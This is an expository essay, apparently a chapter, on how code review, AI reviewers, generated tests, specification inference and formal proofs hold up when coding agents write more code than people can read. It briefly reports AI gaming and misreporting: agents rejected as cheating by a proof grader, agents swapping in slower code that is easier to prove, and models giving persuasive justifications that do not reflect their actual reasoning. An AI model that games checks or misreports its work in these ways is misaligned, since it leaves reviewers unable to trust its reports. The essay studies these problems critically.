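Agents have made writing code much faster, but people still read it at about the same speed. IBM's inspections in the 1970s used four people and covered roughly 150 lines an hour. If the firm with the customer list goes from 10,000 new lines a year to 30,000, inspecting them all this way would take about 800 hours of staff time instead of 270. Hardly any firm reviews so thoroughly now, but lighter reviews take time too. A team that triples its output has to find more reviewers, spend less time on each change or let some changes through unread, and one company whose records researchers have studied in detail did all three.

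### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, employs several hundred engineers and set no limit on their use of AI coding tools.

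He and colleagues used the difference-in-differences method of the Cursor study because early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their coworkers, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. They measured how each developer's output changed after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. The method can still mislead if developers changed how they worked in the same month they took up AI.

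The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the main estimate, developers' own use of AI raised their output by about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and He and colleagues couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI. Whatever the cause, reviewers had to handle all the extra code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

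| | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages don't show how much the totals changed. Suppose the company had 1,000 pull requests a month before the target. Reviewers would have commented on 390 of them and approved about 500 without comment, leaving 110 that no person reviewed. At the end, there would be 3,100 a month. Reviewers would comment on about 650, more than before, but about 990 would get no human review.

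The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the extra pull requests without comment. Pull requests that received a human comment also remained slow to merge. The slowest tenth of them took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the rise. The company's overall times improved in 2026 only because more pull requests merged without a human comment.

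### Did the code get worse?

If weaker review had let many more faults through, developers should have reverted or fixed more changes. He and colleagues found no sudden increase in either. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. To measure fixes, they checked how often a developer whose pull request was merged opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests than after others. But these developers also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier overall, not especially busy with repairs.

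He and colleagues rightly call these measures coarse. A bug fix followed about 45% of pull requests within a week, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the pull request before them. The data didn't show which files each fix changed, so there was no way to tell which fixes were related. If the share of pull requests that needed a quick repair doubled from 1% to 2%, the 45% figure would rise by at most one percentage point, which would be easy to miss. The share of reverts can also fall simply because the company adds more harmless changes. Neither measure covers outages, faults that nobody has found yet, or code that has become harder to change.

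Less reassuringly, the researchers estimated that at the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. They had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones.

Nearly all of the fall in review was in reviews with comments, while the share of pull requests approved without comment stayed at about half. A company that was dropping its least useful reviews would presumably have dropped the ones without comments first. Still, much of the lost review may have been unnecessary. When Google studied its own reviews, only two of 44 developers said that the comments on a recent change had found a bug, so a company could skip many such reviews and lose little. AI reviewers also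 took over at the same time and may have caught what people would have caught.

The other possibility is that the loss hasn't shown yet. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. Five months is long enough for obvious crashes to appear, but often not for someone to find a security hole, and problems with the structure of code may take years to become expensive. A large increase in obvious failures therefore seems unlikely at this company, but the study offers little evidence about slower kinds of damage.

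### Review elsewhere

This company was unusually keen on AI, but reviewers elsewhere have also been commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how many comments human reviewers wrote per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other pull requests. The rate fell for both groups, so the cause is probably reviewers' workload more than special confidence in AI, although some of the other pull requests may contain undetected AI code.

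*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-source projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and humans, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. Figures for agents' pull requests alone can therefore make them seem more neglected than they are. Of the 33,596 that the paper examined, 61% had no review, and 59% of the reviewed ones had only AI reviewers. The content of the reviews differed more. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human ones. Such an instruction looks like human oversight in a project's statistics even if the person has not assessed the code.

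The extra reviewing also falls on core developers, whose time is scarcest. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) found that after GitHub Copilot was introduced, they reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own.

In November 2026, LeadDev published a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and both results make its product look more necessary.

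In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. That is hard to reconcile with the company study unless "review" includes a quick look. The term does seem to be used that loosely, because 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones.

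### How well do people judge AI-written code?

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request if some doubt remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

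Experiments give less reason to expect this strictness in practice. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and co-authors, who asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether the revision was labeled as a person's or an AI's. The label had no reliable effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex. This is a concern for agents' pull requests, which tend to be larger than others.

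Smaller experiments with students gave mixed results. In one, 37 students accepted slightly fewer pull requests when the supposed author was a machine, in this case a repair tool from before LLMs. In another, with 28 students, those who knew an LLM had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures of repair. Marking code as AI-written may therefore help reviewers a little, but smaller and simpler pull requests would probably help more.

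Giving reviewers an AI's comments doesn't reliably help either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by an LLM. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time, and were no more confident in their conclusions. The comments drew their attention to whatever the comments covered, which helps only if they cover the right things.

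### Cognitive debt

Hasty review can also leave a team with code that nobody understands. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt". Even clean, correct code can create it, because it lies in what the team knows about the code and not, like technical debt, in the code itself. Cognitive debt builds up when a team merges code faster than people can absorb it, and it slows later changes because someone must first work out what the code does.

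Suppose an agent writes the renewal function so that a customer who joined on 31 January pays next on 1 March. A year later, the customer complains. The code is short and easy to read, but no one at the firm knows whether anybody chose that date. An agent could explain the code in seconds, which would reduce the debt, but it couldn't recover the reason for the date if nobody chose it.

There is some experimental evidence that people retain less when AI writes the code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who programmed with ChatGPT with others who could use Google but no AI. The ChatGPT group performed better but remembered less. On average, the ChatGPT users considered 45% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81% in the Google group.

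Students doing a short exercise are a poor model of a team that works on the same program for years. The experiment by Borg and co-authors found that developers could extend AI-assisted code as quickly as other code, but this doesn't show that cognitive debt is harmless, because the people extending the code hadn't written it in either case. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how much the original developers would have understood, and a team loses that understanding when an agent takes their place.

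### How many faults do AI reviewers catch?

If people can't review all the code, AI could review it for them. Yang and colleagues tested this with bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which had to be fixed later. The researchers gave an AI reviewer each pull request that had introduced a bug, without telling it that there was one, and counted the bug as caught if any of the AI's first five comments identified it.

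Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the 1,000 bugs, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Human reviewers had caught 50% of the bugs, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the ones they missed, so together they would have caught 82.1%. This is strong evidence for adding an AI reviewer, but weaker evidence for removing the human one, because people were better at spotting problems that make code hard to maintain.

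The same method performed as much as 25.5% worse on 800 bugs from a large company's private code. Only 23% of these bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding others required knowledge of the rest of the system or of what the business needed. Every pull request in the test contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often an AI reviewer would object to sound code.

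A reviewer is most valuable for catching faults that the tests missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 agent-written patches to Django that had passed a benchmark's tests. By stricter standards, 55 of them were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. Opus 5.5 at high effort did best but still accepted 45% of the wrong patches, compared with 67% at low effort. Across all effort levels, the three models rejected the patch in 27 of the 315 reviews of correct patches, or about 9%.

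The 45% may be too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reasonable reviewer could have accepted some of them. But Shen and colleagues build a tool that uses AI reviewers, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad. Even if the true figure were half that, a team that relied on the AI reviewer alone would still merge more than a fifth of the wrong patches that had passed its tests.

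### When writer and reviewer share a blind spot

A reviewer's average catch rate can be misleading if the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the writer. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty and the reviewer misses 20% of the faulty ones. Then 0.10 × 0.20, or 2% of all changes, are faulty and pass review. But suppose the writer and reviewer share a blind spot that covers half of the faults. The reviewer misses all of those (5% of all changes) and 20% of the others (1%), so 6% of all changes are faulty and pass review, three times as many.

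In general, if a share *f* of changes is faulty, a share *s* of the faults lies in the reviewer's blind spot, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of the other, visible faults, then *f* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*) of all changes are faulty and pass review. When *s* is large, catching more of the visible faults hardly helps. Halving *m* to 10% only reduces the 6% to 5.5%. Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot reduces it to 5.2%, even if that reviewer catches 80% of the remaining visible faults. With no blind spot, the same second reviewer would reduce the share from 2% to 0.4%.

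The figure of one half in this example is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for current agents. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured something close to it using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and documentation. When the same model reviewed the work twice in separate sessions, 52.2% of the errors that either review found appeared in both. For two different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Together, two reviews by different models found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model.

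Some of this gain may have come from the second model being better, since two reviews by that model alone did about as well as the mixed pair. The test also used planted errors rather than the model's own mistakes, which are presumably harder for it to see. Using a different model won't remove the problem entirely. Song cites an analysis by Kim and co-authors which found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

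Small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) suggest that shared blind spots are likely in rules specific to an industry. In all five attempts, Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, but it did much worse on industry rules. One function had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude said the swapped values were correct in every attempt. Gemini caught that bug every time, but all four reviewers missed an error in a rule for coding medical diagnoses. These tests used only a handful of bugs, which Zietsman chose to test the idea. But changing models wouldn't help much with the firm's own billing rules, because they would be even less familiar to any model than a published medical standard.

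It doesn't follow that an agent should never review its own work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems:

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably when it reviewed them, while Claude fixed three of its own and broke three. When GPT-5.5, a weaker model, reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13, which left fewer of them correct than no review would have. The reviewers couldn't run the programs they rewrote. Running the tests after each rewrite would probably have prevented many of the new errors.

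A team choosing an AI reviewer should therefore test it on the faults the team's coding agent makes. A reviewer that scores well on other people's bugs could still miss many of the agent's.

### Inspecting evidence instead of code

Aleti and colleagues accept that people can't read everything agents write. They propose "evidence-centric inspection", in which a person judges whether relying on the code is sufficiently justified, usually without reading all of it. The agent's pull request would show how the code meets each requirement, which important decisions the agent made and why, what it was unsure about, and how the code might fail. Supporting material could include test results, specifications or proofs. Review would also continue after release, with agents monitoring the code in use.

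For the renewal function, the most useful evidence might be one sentence saying that the request didn't specify when to next bill customers who were billed on 31 January, so the code bills them on 1 March. Someone who knows the firm's billing rules could judge that decision in seconds, but could easily overlook it in a long patch. Such evidence would direct reviewers' limited attention to the points where they know something the agent doesn't. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny.

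The main weakness is that the agent selects the evidence. Aleti and colleagues acknowledge that trustworthiness would then depend partly on what the system "chooses to reveal". If the agent never considered 31 January, its summary would list three passed tests and no open questions. The evidence would miss the same case as the code, and the reviewer would no longer be reading the code that might have exposed the problem. A well-written justification could make this worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can lead models to defend wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they reached them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves open when an agent's evidence provides independent assurance and when it only passes the uncertainty on to the reviewer.

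A partial remedy is to let someone other than the agent decide which changes people inspect. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rights or databases should go to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote them. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review, but engineers who ship risky changes without requesting a review have their work reviewed until their record improves. Under a rule like Gill's, a person would review the renewal function because it bills customers, even if its summary was reassuring.

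A team could also read a random sample of the remaining changes in full. If engineers read 200 changes whose evidence looked sound and found faults in four, they could estimate that about 2% of such changes were faulty, or more if they had missed any. The team would also need to record the faults that reach users, but only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations did this.

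## What can generated tests, inferred specifications and proofs add?

An agent can support its patch with tests, an inferred specification of what the code is meant to do, or a formal proof. Roychoudhury and colleagues discuss these roughly from weakest to strongest. Generated tests bring "some initial degree of trust", inferred specifications help the agent justify its changes, and formal proofs give more trust than testing alone. Stronger evidence rules out more mistakes in the code. But all of it depends on someone's understanding of what the code should do, and if that understanding is the agent's, it may be wrong.

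### When an agent tests its own patch

To generate a test, an agent chooses an input, works out from the request what the result should be, and runs its patch on that input. The project's own tests are seldom enough. As Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2024) note in *SpecRover*, people usually report bugs in programs that already pass all their tests. The agent's test can be wrong too, which gives four cases:

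| | The test is right | The test is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is right | They agree | They disagree, and the agent may spoil a good patch to make the test pass |
| The patch is wrong | They disagree if the test reaches the fault, and agree if it doesn't | They agree if both contain the same mistake |

A disagreement at least shows that something is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a single misreading of the request can produce it.

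Suppose the firm with the customer list asks an agent to charge a late fee when a payment is more than ten days overdue. Under the firm's contracts, that means working days, but the agent assumes calendar days. It writes the code, then a test in which a payment due on Monday 2 March 2026 arrives on Friday 13 March and incurs the fee. The payment is eleven calendar days late but only nine working days late. The patch passes this test and would pass any others based on the same assumption, so the firm starts charging late fees that customers don't owe.

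A hypothetical example shows how such tests can still help. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests and misreads ten, so that the patch and the test are wrong in the same way. It understands the other 90 but makes a coding mistake in 18 of them. Its tests catch 15 of these mistakes and wrongly reject six of the 72 good patches. In total, 79 patches pass, and 13 of them are wrong. That is about 16%, compared with 28% of all the patches, so the tests were well worth running. But ten of the 13 are misreadings, which the tests missed because they were based on the same misreadings.

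A person who knows the billing rules could catch the misreading by looking at the test instead of the patch. *Trusted Automated Programming* (Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla, 2025), a report on a research meeting, summarises a talk by Saikat Chakraborty of Microsoft Research in which developers refine their request by going through unit tests with the model. Chakraborty said this can significantly improve the accuracy of the code. It works only if the possible readings give different results in the test. Anyone at the firm would object to a test that charges a fee on 13 March, but a test with a payment two months late would look fine, because the fee is due under both readings.

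Ray and Roychoudhury ask whether agents could explain their work through property-based tests, which state a general rule and check it on many inputs. Here the rule might be that no payment within ten calendar days of its due date incurs a fee. Written in plain words, the rule takes seconds to read, and a reader can see and question the word "calendar".

### Recovering what a function is meant to do

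The agent might also have found the right reading by itself. If the billing code already contains a function called `working_days_between`, the agent has good reason to doubt that "days" means calendar days. Researchers call this specification inference. It matters because a bug report usually describes how the whole program should behave, while the agent has to change one function whose purpose nobody wrote down.

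AutoCodeRover, an early agent of this kind, treats a program as a tree of classes and functions and searches it for clues. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024) describes how the agent handled a request to Django, the website framework. When a user submitted an invalid choice in a form, the error message was supposed to show that choice.

1. The agent took the class name `ModelChoiceField` from the report. It searched for that class and a similar one, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, and guessed that a method called `clean` might matter.
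2. The search showed that `ModelChoiceField` had no `clean` method but did have two others that looked relevant. It also showed that the similar class already put the invalid value into its message.
3. The agent read both methods and picked the one that raised the error.
4. A second agent wrote a patch that inserted the value in much the same way as the similar class.

The similar class in effect served as the specification. AutoCodeRover solved 19% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Zhang and Fan judged about two thirds of its patches correct and acceptable.

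SpecRover, its successor, writes down the intent it infers. One agent writes a test that reproduces the bug. Another searches the code and describes how each function it reads should behave once the bug is fixed. A patching agent receives the suspect functions and these descriptions. A reviewing agent then sees the test's results on the old and patched code, along with a warning that both the test and the patch may be wrong. It can send either back with an explanation. If it approves the patch, SpecRover runs the project's existing tests and starts again if they fail. A correct patch sometimes has to break an old test, so after several failures a last agent uses the bug report to pick the most promising candidate.

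In one task, a function in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, crashed on a list of letters because a helper tried to turn every item into a number. SpecRover inferred that the helper should accept such text without converting it. Its first patch fixed only one of two conversions, and the test crashed with the same error. The reviewing agent explained why, and the second patch fixed both.

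SpecRover solved 93 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 31%. Ruan and colleagues compared the 93 patches with the developers' fixes by hand and found 56 equivalent. The other 37 passed the benchmark's weak tests but did something different. SpecRover's descriptions were somewhat better than its patches, and in 72 of 101 cases they covered similar intent to the developer's title for the real fix.

These 2024 figures come from much weaker models, but the failures are still instructive. Of the 207 tasks that SpecRover didn't solve, 107 had ambiguous bug reports. An agent can't infer an intention that appears in neither the report nor the code. It can also infer the wrong intention from faulty code. If the firm's old reminder emails count calendar days by mistake, the agent may well apply the same rule to the fee, just as agents copy insecure code from neighbouring files.

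The team behind AutoCodeRover has continued its work at Sonar. Sonar (2026) announced in February that the team's newer agent had solved 52.6% of the full SWE-bench, compared with 19.3% for SpecRover. It also scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels as flawed. The underlying models improved so much between the two agents that we can learn little about specification inference from these scores.

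*Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* (2026) isolates the effect better by changing the bug report while keeping the agent the same. On 100 SWE-bench Lite issues, refined reports raised AutoCodeRover's success rate by 53%, which works out to roughly 47 issues solved before and 72 after. Agentless gained even more. A clearer statement of what the code should do can evidently help an agent a lot.

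Other recent systems correct the specification before they rely on it. In *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (2026), an agent first repairs its flawed description of a function and then repairs the code to match. *Project Prometheus* (2026) has one agent infer a specification that a computer can run, and validates it before another agent writes the patch. The validation uses an oracle known to be right, which an ordinary project would have to supply itself. *AfterVibe* (2026) extracts the specification from the developer's conversation with the agent as well as from the code changes. If somebody at the firm had mentioned working days in passing, the specification would then include that remark.

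### Agents that decline when unsure

SpecRover's reviewing agent can also withhold doubtful patches, in line with Ray and Roychoudhury's advice that an agent had "better say no than hallucinate". SpecRover had a reproducing test for 119 tasks, and 42 of its patches for those tasks (35%) were correct. The reviewing agent accepted 52 of the patches, of which 26 (50%) were correct. A developer who looked only at the accepted patches would have avoided 51 wrong ones and missed 16 correct ones.

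Whether that is a good trade depends on what a wrong patch costs. Suppose a correct patch saves an engineer *s* hours, reading any patch takes *r* hours, and the engineer fails to notice a share *m* of the wrong ones, each of which later costs *d* hours. A patch that is right with probability *p* is worth showing if *p* × *s* is more than *r* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *d*. Rearranged, that means:

*p* > (*r* + *m* × *d*) / (*s* + *m* × *d*)

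Suppose a correct patch saves two hours and reading a patch takes half an hour. If the engineer notices every wrong patch, a patch is worth reading when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the engineer misses one wrong patch in five and loses ten hours to each one missed, the threshold rises to about 63%. If the engineer misses half of them, it is about 79%. Developers may therefore reasonably prefer an agent that attempts less and is right more often, especially when they are too busy to review carefully. For a throwaway script, a missed error wastes almost no time, so even a patch that is unlikely to be right can be worth reading.

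Trying again after a failed check can have the opposite effect to declining, though the two look similar. In May 2026, Sonar launched an agent that repairs the problems its code scanner finds. According to Sonar, the agent scans every fix and replaces any that fail, so developers see "only verified changes". "Verified" means that the fix passed Sonar's automatic scan, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof.

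Suppose a team has 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. On the easy bugs, 90 of an agent's first fixes are right, five are wrong but pass the scan, and five fail it. On the hard ones, five are right, 20 are wrong but pass, and 75 fail. If the agent declines whenever a fix fails, it delivers 120 fixes, of which 95 (79%) are right. If it retries, with the same odds each time, until every bug has a fix that passes, it delivers 200, of which about 115 (57%) are right. Most of the 80 extra fixes are for hard bugs and are wrong, even though they pass the scan. An agent that retries should therefore stop after a few attempts, or at least report how many it needed.

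### What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification relies on three kinds of statement. A precondition is what must be true before a function runs, and a postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. An invariant stays true throughout a process, such as on every pass through a loop.

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. The obvious postcondition is that the output is in order. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it looks like this:

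```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The second line means that no item in the output `b` is larger than a later one. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this perfectly, since an empty list has no items out of order. The specification therefore needs another line:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
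```

This line requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If it only required the same values to appear, the function could turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3. With both lines, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable result. For a list of customers sorted by city, the specification would still allow either of two customers in Leeds to come first.

Insertion sort takes the items in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Its invariant is that after *k* steps, the first *k* items are in order and the whole list still holds the original items. This is true at the start, when *k* is zero. If each step keeps it true, it is still true after the last step, when *k* equals the length of the list and the invariant is the same as the postcondition. This argument covers lists of every length, which no number of tests could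 do.

Preconditions need as much attention as postconditions, because they can exclude the inputs that cause a fault. The firm's renewal function crashes when given 31 January. If its preconditions required a day of the month no higher than 28 and a year before 9999 (the last year Python's dates allow), a verifier could prove that it never crashes. The proof would be valid, but the customer who joined on 31 January would still have a problem, because the code that calls the function would now have to handle that date.

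Proofs work especially well for untrusted authors because a machine checks each one, whether an expert or an unreliable model wrote it. Dafny and Verus, a similar verifier for Rust, leave most of the logical steps to an automatic solver. Lean requires a complete proof, which a small program then checks. The main precaution is to forbid new assumptions, since an agent that is allowed to assume something false can prove anything.

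### How often AI can write the proof

Before LLMs, such proofs took too much work for most projects. The best-known exception is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and co-authors reported in 2009 that designing and writing it took about two person-years. The proof took about 11 person-years, or 20 including the research and tools they developed along the way. Even by the lower figure, one person verified only three or four lines per working day on average.

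*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) gave ordinary LLMs thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these rates don't rank the tools fairly. Success also depends heavily on the tasks. On the 77 classical algorithms in *AlgoVeri*, Gemini-3 Flash succeeded on only 40.3% in Dafny.

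Three studies from the second half of 2026 show how much agents have improved since then. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used short programs from a benchmark of competition problems. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removed the proofs from real systems software that people had already verified. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write and prove whole repositories.

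| Study | What the agent received | What it wrote | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Short programs and their specifications | Proofs in Lean | All 1,007 problems (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | The 50 problems with the longest known proofs | Proofs in Verus | 49 of 50 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Silva and colleagues | Systems code without its supporting lemmas | Proofs in Verus | 52 of 60 targets (GPT-6 Sol) |
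| Ye and colleagues | Specifications for whole repositories | Code and proofs in Lean | 27 of 43 repositories (GPT-5.5) |

The Lean proofs in the first row took a median of 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20 each. Serbanuta and colleagues work for a verification company, but their interest in the result matters little because Lean checked every proof. Much of the success comes from letting the agent read the checker's error messages and try again. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 problems in the second row on its first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. *Eureka* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another Lean benchmark. General models without such feedback proved at most 19.6% of the tasks, even with 128 attempts at each, while agents that revised their proofs all reached at least 84.7%. Retrying is much safer here than with Sonar's scan because, as long as the specification is fixed, a wrong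 proof won't pass however often the agent tries.

Larger programs are harder to prove correct because their proofs rest on lemmas, intermediate results that somebody has to think of first. Silva and colleagues cite a score of 93.9% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark that supplies the lemmas. They removed the lemmas step by step, creating a series of levels for each target. GPT-6 Sol proved 52 of 60 targets with no lemmas left, but it could reliably solve only 35% of all the levels. The eight targets it failed must therefore contain at least about two thirds of the levels, so it failed mostly on the programs with the most elaborate proofs.

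Ye and colleagues found something similar. Their best agent proved 87% of individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Its failures were concentrated in some repositories, where the proofs needed shared lemmas that it never found. If the failures had been spread evenly, it would have completed almost no repositories, because the average one has about 63 specifications. For about 14% of the specifications it failed to prove, the grader had rejected its work as cheating. The agents had 90 minutes, and newer models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

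### Proofs of the wrong thing

In all of these studies, somebody else had supplied the specification. A firm that wants a proof usually has to write the specification first, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that software engineers are reluctant to do so. An agent could write it, but models may be worse at writing specifications than at writing code. On the benchmark that Serbanuta and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code on its first attempt for 92% of problems and a correct specification for 48%.

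Verification can establish very little when the specification is missing or too weak. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of small exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had checked such things as whether they would eventually finish, but nothing in them required it to check their answers. Only 1.9% had a postcondition tied to a separate specification.

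Most of those programs were probably fine, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the exercises' basic tests, but the verification added very little evidence of that. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results more than the system, which had copied the form of the examples in its instructions.

Their own system accepts only programs whose postconditions refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. A few of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests. But a proof can easily succeed against a weak specification. Vempaty and colleagues describe a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires the result to be zero or more. A function that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct result for the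 list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

One remedy is to test the specification by giving it wrong answers that it should reject. Vempaty and colleagues did this with 1,316 programs that their system had verified and that had also passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) had specifications that passed this check. The other programs may still be correct, but their proofs don't establish it. Like any test, this check finds only the weaknesses that the chosen wrong answers expose.

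Specifications written by people also have faults. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their collection that a trivial program could satisfy. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. When a specification can be met, this method can't show that it is the one people wanted.

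Reading the specification instead of the code can help a reviewer. For sorting, the specification takes two lines and the code perhaps a dozen. But for reversing the digits of a number, one of Serbanuta and colleagues' problems, the specification is about twice as long as the program and works through the digits in much the same way. A reviewer would save no time by reading it, and could easily overlook a mistake that appears in both.

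If the agent writes the specification from its own reading of the request, a proof has the same weakness as a generated test. The agent that misunderstood the late fee would write a postcondition that uses calendar days, then correctly prove that the code meets it. In the example of 100 requests, proofs would expose all 18 coding mistakes, but the code for the ten misread requests would still be wrong, despite being proved to meet its specification. Someone who knows the contracts has to read the postcondition to catch this kind of error.

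A specification can also be correct but leave out something important. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes meet a specification with an impractically slow program. For example, a sorting function could meet its specification by trying every order until it finds the right one, but for 20 items that could take up to 2.4 billion billion tries. In five cases, Ye and colleagues saw agents replace an efficient method with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove. A specification can also leave out security, as the one for the firm's CSV export did.

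### What lies outside the proof

Even with the right specification, a proof guarantees correct behaviour only if its assumptions about what the code depends on are true. The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written machine code worked correctly. A proof about the firm's late fee would assume that the list of public holidays is right, so fees could still be wrong if nobody had entered next year's holidays.

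Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such faults in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems spread their work over several computers, which makes them hard to get right. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the finding that all of the bugs were where verified code met the specification, the layer connecting it to its surroundings, or the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves after more than eight months of looking.

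MIT's lecture handout *Study of correctness of verified systems* mentions a typical gap in a specification, the missing requirement that the system carry out a repeated request at most once. Suppose a customer's payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the customer's computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't cover this, the server can charge the customer twice and still satisfy every property that was proved.

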